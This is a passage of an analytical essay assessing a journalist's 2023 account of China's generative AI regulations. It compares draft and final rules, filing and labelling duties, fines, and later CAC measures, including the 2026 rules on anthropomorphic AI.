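- The small maximum fine was a tacit encouragement to keep building AI.

Yang quotes Matt Sheehan for the view that separate rules offer "specific remedies for specific problems" but are "piecemeal". Yang himself describes officials as playing "whack-a-mole" and raises the worry about long-term strategy. He also makes the point about the fine himself, and supports it with a quotation from the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who describes the Chinese state as an "advocate, sponsor, and investor in AI" as well as a regulator.

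### Sensible limits and state control

The draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, fits Yang's description of a mixture. Article 7 barred training data that infringed intellectual property and required consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 4 required measures against discrimination, but also required generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". Article 9 required users to give their real identities.

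A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that month gave a similar assessment of the draft. It described requirements that resembled principles often promoted as democratic, alongside an obvious intention to strengthen government control, and noted that the draft did not cover the government's own use of AI.

Yang slightly overstated how much transparency the rules required. He wrote that companies would have to be open about how they obtained training data and hired people to label it. Article 17 of the draft covered the source of the data and the rules for labelling, but not hiring, and companies had to provide the information only as regulators required. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires companies to explain these matters to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets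 confidential (Article 19). A provision that Western critics of AI might have welcomed thus became mainly a tool of state oversight.

The duty to uphold socialist values remained, but the real-name clause was removed. Its removal probably made little practical difference, because the deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots and required providers to verify users' identities.

### What the Interim Measures reused

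Yang's "web of rules" claim is his easiest to check. The table compares the final Interim Measures with their draft and with the deep synthesis provisions, in the translation held by AGORA.

| Duty | Deep synthesis provisions | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the algorithm | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters (Art. 19) | Before public launch, with no test stated (Art. 6) | Services that meet the test (Art. 17) |
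| Assess security | New products and functions that meet the test (Art. 20) | Before public launch, with no test stated (Art. 6) | Services that meet the test (Art. 17) |
| Label images, video and other content | Technical marks and visible labels (Arts. 16 and 17) | As the deep synthesis provisions require (Art. 16) | As the deep synthesis provisions require (Art. 12) |
| Verify identity | Yes (Art. 9) | Yes, under the Cybersecurity Law (Art. 9) | No clause |
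| Deal with illegal output | Act, keep records and report (Art. 10) | Filter it and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it, retrain the model and report, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Handle complaints | Yes (Art. 12) | Yes (Art. 13) | Yes (Art. 15) |
| Fine | No sum (Art. 22) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | No sum (Art. 21) |

The Interim Measures relied on existing rules for their labelling system and the legal basis for filing. Article 12 refers to the deep synthesis provisions by name, and Article 17 refers to the recommendation algorithm provisions. In The China Project's podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), the host cited Daum's view that the deep synthesis provisions were the "direct ancestor" of the draft.

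The CAC narrowed the filing duty to services that meet the public opinion test, as it had already done when revising its deep synthesis draft.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives several reasons why the CAC needed a third regulation even if the older provisions already covered chatbots. Officials had written the deep synthesis provisions with deepfakes in mind, and labels do less to address the problems of machine-written text than those of fake video. Language models were also becoming general-purpose tools. Finally, the provisions covered only services offered over the internet, so they excluded generative AI that runs offline.

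Sheehan's explanation supports Yang's claim about a web of rules, but it also shows a drawback of building one. Within five months of finishing the deep synthesis provisions, the CAC proposed another regulation for almost the same applications.

### Was the small fine an encouragement?

Yang pointed out that the draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, was minuscule for any company able to build a large language model. He acknowledged that repeated fines could add up, but thought the amount showed the rules were not meant to scare companies away from AI.

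The fine is weak evidence for that. The recommendation algorithm provisions and the 2022 deep synthesis draft had set the same range, so the CAC may have copied a standard figure. The fine was also a fallback under Article 20 of the generative AI draft. Regulators would first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and similar legislation. They could impose the fine only where those laws had no applicable provision, and then together with an order to suspend or end the service, which would matter far more to a chatbot company.

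Article 21 of the Interim Measures drops the fine but keeps the warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspensions. A company that fails to file may still face a fine of the same size under the recommendation algorithm provisions.

Other parts of the final text support Yang's conclusion better. The draft had required generated content to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The Interim Measures require only effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Article 6 promotes shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. Teng (2023) reported that experts thought the rules had been diluted as Beijing tried to encourage domestic companies.

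Angela Zhang took the argument further, writing in a Taipei Times column (2023) that the government was trying to bolster the industry, not hamper it. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argued that laws can influence behaviour even without punishment, by conveying information and helping people coordinate. On her account, the Interim Measures signalled to investors, ministries and local governments that Beijing wanted AI to grow. This mattered because the state's crackdown on tech companies between 2020 and 2022 had frightened investors.

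Companies still faced a heavy burden despite this encouragement. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the previous four years. Before releasing a generative model to the public, a company must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting subversion to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. Companies could learn very little from the fine about these burdens, which they faced before launch.

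### More rules, and still no AI law

Yang underestimated how fast the CAC would move. He expected regulators to take a few more months to finish the rules, and companies to have months after that before the rules took effect. But the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July, six weeks after his newsletter, and the measures came into force on 15 August.

In January 2024 he returned to the subject in two articles for MIT Technology Review. One was a worldwide forecast with his colleagues Melissa Heikkilä and Tate Ryan-Mosley, which the Boston Global Forum reprinted as *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024). It predicted that policies would start to turn into concrete action that year, which did not fit China very well because its first binding rules were almost two years old. In *Four Lessons From 2023 That Tell Us Where AI Regulation is Going*, Ryan-Mosley (2024)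 later summed up the forecast's broader expectation that each country's existing strategy would probably continue and expand. This joint prediction was right about China.

Yang wrote the other article, "Four things to know about China's new AI rules in 2024", alone. According to the consultant van Rijmenam's summary in *Navigating the AI Maze*, its four subjects were a comprehensive AI law, a "negative list" of areas forbidden to AI companies, third-party evaluations of models, and a lenient approach to copyright. The summary also mentions doubts about whether one law could cover such a varied technology.

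Those doubts look justified so far. In June 2023, China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing an AI law that year. Bird & Bird's *TMT 2023 Annual Review and 2024 Outlook* noted that the legislature's five-year plan three months later did not include one. The legislature's annual work plans for 2025 and 2026 did include AI legislation, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found no official draft.

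Instead, in October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500, a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and tightening oversight of AI's ethics, risks and security. The article imposes no detailed duties on companies, but it gives later AI rules a firmer basis in statute.

The CAC meanwhile kept adding separate rules. Its 2025 labelling measures built on the marks and visible notices that the deep synthesis provisions had introduced, and came with national standards to help companies apply them. A facial recognition regulation also required filing, according to Chambers.

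On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning products that simulate human personalities and emotions, such as virtual companions. The University of Cologne describes the measures as the world's first dedicated regulation of such services. Zhang Linghan (2026), a law professor, says in *Progressive AI regulation*, an essay for China Daily, that they require companies to disclose that users are dealing with AI and to protect vulnerable groups, including children and the elderly. The CAC's draft on digital humans, published the same month, covered another kind of synthetic person.

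Yang ended his newsletter by joking that another viral product might force the government to write more rules by the time the new ones took effect. Another viral product did lead to more rules, but it took longer than that.

### The case for separate rules

In February 2023, the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* compared China's series of narrow rules with the European Union's AI Act, a single law for nearly all uses of AI. It warned that China could end up with a patchwork of rules that were poorly considered and expensive to follow. But it also pointed out that the algorithm registry worked across several regulations, which gave them some coherence.

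Sheehan developed this into the best answer to his own criticism, which Yang had quoted. He called the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because once officials have built a standard way to collect information, they can use it in the next regulation and change the questions as needed. Separate rules also give officials practice. Regulators started with a crude understanding of algorithms, but by 2026, Sheehan wrote, years of designing tests and reviewing results had given them a much better grasp of the technology and made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

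The Chinese government calls the method "small, fast, flexible". Each regulation addresses a limited problem, reuses tools from earlier ones and leaves many details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Zhang Linghan, whom Sheehan lists as a notable scholar in China's AI governance debate, likewise argues that rules should respond to risks people can already observe and improve with each version. She wrote for a state-owned newspaper, and her essay offers principles and examples more than evidence of results.

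The record of reuse is stronger evidence. The CAC has applied the filing duty to recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, and in November 2026 it brought its procedures together on one website. Officials did not start afresh each time, so "whack-a-mole" is a poor description. They would have had to revise a comprehensive law too. Yang noted that European lawmakers had to add generative AI to their draft after years of work on it.

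The method still has drawbacks. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence 'Law(s)' in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the laws as fragmented and recommend legislating in phases, with more consistency between sectors. That would keep much of the flexibility Sheehan values while addressing Yang's concern about the long term.

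Chinese AI companies largely caught up with American ones while these rules were in force, which shows that strict regulation and rapid progress can coexist. But this success does not settle whether Yang's judgement has held up. Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused the progress, and he gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power.

### Strict about speech, lenient about other risks

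Angela Zhang objects that the rules may protect the wrong things. She wrote in 2024 that the Interim Measures and similar local legislation offered "little protective value to the Chinese public", and that leniency could delay regulation until AI caused accidents or even disasters. The state had reasons to be lenient. It invested in AI, supplied data and was a major customer. American export controls were already holding Chinese companies back, and the economy was weak. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet seriously threatened political stability.

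Sheehan calls the same system burdensome, but he and Zhang disagree less than this suggests. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports Zhang's view that the legislation is strict only about speech and content. Most of the burden Sheehan describes comes from tests of models' outputs. A company can spend months preparing acceptable answers about politics while facing much weaker demands on other risks.

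Zhang also expects the leniency to be temporary. She sees a cycle in which the government gives companies room to grow, suddenly becomes strict and then relaxes again, as it did with Alibaba and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a milder shift. After ChatGPT's release, Beijing prioritized economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility to help Chinese companies catch up. Leaders became more confident after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and they promised to create and improve AI laws.

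Since then the rules have moved beyond speech. Sheehan lists mandatory labelling, psychological harm and job losses among the government's newer concerns. This weakens Zhang's description of the system as it stood in 2024, but not necessarily her warning about delay.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a good example. Article 10 of the April 2023 draft would have required providers to prevent excessive reliance or addiction among all users. The Interim Measures narrowed this to minors. Almost three years later, the CAC returned to the problem in its measures on human-like AI. In Sheehan's view, this is how the system should work, with regulators leaving a gap, learning more and then filling it. But adults who became dependent on an AI companion in the meantime went without a protection that the CAC had already drafted.
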